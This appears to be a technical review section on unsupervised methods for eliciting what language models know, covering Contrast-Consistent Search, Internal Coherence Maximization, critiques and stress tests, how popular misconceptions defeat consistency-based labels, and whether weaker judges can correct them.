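*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that truth has a structure that few other features share. Either a statement or its negation is true, but not both, so their probabilities should add up to 1. If a model represents truth internally, a program might find that representation by looking for this pattern, even when the model's output is false.

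Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), gives the model each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while reading, and subtracts the average for each version to remove the trace of the word itself. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The probe minimises

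(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The loss, which is computed without labels, is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Two probabilities of 0.5 are also consistent, but the second term raises their loss to 0.25, which discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The loss doesn't specify which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored it both ways and reported the higher accuracy.

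Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the consistency condition is much less selective than this argument requires. Let h be any yes-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss.

The problem also appeared in practice. When the researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of film reviews, the probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. CCS also made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, so the consistency condition probably contributed little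 to CCS's accuracy.

The objection has four premises, and most of them also apply to voting.

| Premise | Does it apply to majority voting? |
|---|---|
| A consistency score measures how outputs relate to one another, not to the world. | Yes. A policy that always gives the same answer to a question earns the full reward, whatever the answer is. |
| Features other than truth can be perfectly consistent, including other people's beliefs. | Yes. Voting is even less selective, because answers to different questions can contradict one another at no cost. |
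| The method finds whichever consistent feature is most prominent in the model. | Yes, if "most prominent" means "most frequent among the samples". A stray word rarely changes the result of a calculation, though a stated opinion might. |
| Nothing guarantees that truth is the most prominent feature. | This depends on the subject. In mathematics, mistakes often scatter while correct solutions lead to the same answer. A question with a popular wrong answer lacks this advantage. |

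Agreement is therefore evidence of truth only in subjects where samples tend to share correct answers more than wrong ones, and identifying those subjects requires some checked answers. Adding consistency conditions may not remove this requirement. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can satisfy the same conditions as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before searching for knowledge, but acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may be something else.

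### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by comparing judgements across questions. (This is not the Wen who studied CoT-pass@k.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims True or False. A claim might be that a solution to a maths problem is correct, or that one reply is more helpful than another, so the method doesn't need final answers that match.

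ICM looks for labels that a pre-trained model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. For a labelled set D, the score is

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate each probability, the program shows the model the other claims with their labels and asks it to label xᵢ. If the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness, the model can easily predict each label from the rest.

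Labelling every claim True would also make the labels predictable, just as answering 1 to every problem makes votes unanimous. The contradiction rules are meant to prevent this. Two different answers to one question can't both be correct, and reply A can't be better than reply B while B is better than A. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule on the comparison task, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

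Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model considers most probable given the others.
3. If two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
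4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks over time.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start but only about a 2% chance by the thousandth iteration, so early mistakes are easier to escape.

The separate step for contradictions is necessary because the score penalizes them only slightly. With the usual starting value of α = 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, since the formula counts the pair in both orders. Reducing the probability of one label from 90% to 86.5% lowers the score by the same amount.

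Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on new claims. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

| Source of training labels | GSM8K solutions | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
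| One human annotation per example | – | – | 65.5 |
| Majority of ten labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

ICM came close to the reference labels on two tasks and beat the human annotations on the third. On another task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM and the reference labels both reached about 80% accuracy. Five human annotators reached only 60%, although their labels never contradicted one another, so people's labels can also be perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

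In a larger test at Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies for training a reward model. A chat assistant trained with that reward model scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so this comparison also depends on a model's judgement.

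#### What ICM can't bring out

ICM can only find ideas that are already prominent enough in the model for a few examples to bring them out. To show this, Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with the quality of a poem.

Long inputs are a more practical problem, since the model has to read all the labelled examples at once. A later version splits the examples into parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. People also still have to describe the task or the principles the model should follow, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work.

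*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and maximising it amounts to choosing the behaviours that the pre-trained model can describe most briefly. The theory predicts improvement when the pre-trained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates the data. This condition is hard to verify for exactly the tasks that people can't judge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements, where people disagree about the correct labels. A coherent set of labels there could express one of several coherent moral outlooks.

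### Simpler methods do almost as well

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produce its results. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones. The randomly labelled examples apparently helped by making the task clear. A simple procedure that reused the model's predictions as new examples and removed contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap without searching for the most coherent labels.

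These benchmarks are therefore an easy test for an unsupervised method. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, training on reference labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. Their simple methods mostly produced no improvement, and accuracy with some of them collapsed to between 50% and 55%. They didn't test ICM at this size, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples.

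They also found that the correct labels leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. The program was supposed to use only the rule that different answers to a question can't both be right, but it grouped the answers using their true labels. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question asking for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, so the program required all four to have the same label. If the model labelled any one of them as wrong, it automatically got the other three right. ICM's 90.9% is therefore poor evidence that coherence can overcome misconceptions.

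### Stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests with features that real tasks are likely to have. As a stand-in for ICM, they used the simple procedure of reusing predictions, which takes less compute, so their results apply to ICM only indirectly. They also tested CCS and several other probes, including ones trained on labels from an easier task.

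One test used examples in which another feature was more prominent than truth. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Adding punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy much less. On political statements from a fact-checking website, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt specified accuracy.

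Canavan and colleagues also trained on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, because a monitor for malicious computer commands will see mostly safe ones. They measured the probability that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. Only one method exceeded 0.75. It was trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

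The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no objectively correct label. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the methods were almost equally confident about both. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people relying on the method would have no correct labels to check against.

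### When the model shares a popular mistake

Suppose a model has learned the common misconception that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. (The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.) The training set contains many related questions, such as which month brings the Earth closest to the Sun and whether a perfectly circular orbit would end the seasons. On each question, 12 of 16 samples follow the misconception, three are correct and one has no readable answer.

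The vote gives each of the 12 an advantage of +0.58 and each correct sample −1.73, whereas a verifier would give each correct sample +2.08. More samples wouldn't correct these labels, and larger batches wouldn't cancel their errors, because the errors all reinforce the same belief. Suppose that 80% of the labels in a batch are wrong, and that their errors are as large as the correct gradients but have an alignment of 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the correct gradients. By the earlier formula for misdirection, the update would be about 68 degrees off course even with an enormous batch.

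ICM could make the same mistake. If four claims about the seasons each come from a different question, the contradiction rule has nothing to compare. If the model can predict each label from the other three with 95% probability under the false theory and 90% under the true one, the false labelling scores −10.3 and the true labelling scores −21.1. ICM would then choose the false theory because its labels predict one another better.

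Unlike ordinary voting, comparing questions can also expose a mistake. The model probably knows that Argentina has winter while Canada has summer, which distance from the Sun can't explain. If adding this fact lowered the model's probability for each of the four false labels to 80%, their score would fall to −44.6 and the true theory would score higher. But many people believe both the fact and the false theory, so a model trained on their writing may easily predict the two together.

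Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will fail on widely held misconceptions, but they trained only on mathematics. On TruthfulQA, Llama trained on the majority of ten GPT-4o labels was 10.1 points less accurate than Llama trained on reference labels, while the gap on mathematics was 3.0 points. This fits the prediction but tests it only partially, because the votes came from a different model, stayed fixed, and served as examples to imitate rather than as rewards. A direct test would use a model's own votes as the reward on questions it gets wrong because of a misconception, then ask it new questions about the same misconception.

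Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels taught the model better than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. This helps when that understanding is mostly right, but in the seasons example it would make the false belief easier to learn.

### What a weaker judge can add

Developers can train a model on labels from a less capable judge, such as a smaller model or a person without specialist knowledge, instead of relying on the model's agreement with itself. Researchers call this approach weak-to-strong generalization, and they hope the stronger model will learn the task without copying all the judge's mistakes. Wen and colleagues describe their method as a special case that doesn't use the weak judge at all.

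A judge weaker than the model makes more mistakes, but they may be different from the model's. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 90% of a set of yes-no questions, and all its errors come from the false belief about the seasons. A judge is right on only 70% of the questions in each topic, and its errors are random. On most topics, the model's votes are better training labels. But on the seasons, the judge's labels have a Youden's index of 0.4, so training on them would improve the model on average, while training on the votes would make it worse.

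The judge can also show where the model needs checking, which the model's own samples can't do. The judge disagrees with the model on about 30% of questions on a topic that the model understands, and about 70% on the topic of the seasons, where the model has a false belief. With 20 questions per topic, the chance that the judge disagrees on at least 12 is 89% for the seasons and 0.5% for a topic that the model understands.

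This only works if the judge doesn't share the false belief. A person might well share it, and so might a smaller language model, which has probably read much of the same text. A judge who knows basic astronomy but is worse than the model at most other things would be more useful than a stronger model with the same false belief.

The judge's labels also have to be accurate enough to learn from. In the blog-post experiment, the human labels were right only 53.8% of the time, and models trained on them did much worse than models trained on ICM's labels. But a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 of Anthropic's production-quality human labels was more accurate on average than one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult sets of comparisons, it was 66% accurate, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

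Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on both CCS's consistency objective and correct labels from an easier task. This sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve any of their three problems. They didn't test weak-to-strong methods, some of which also reward a model for making confident predictions. When the model is confident in a popular mistake, that reward would work against the judge's corrections.
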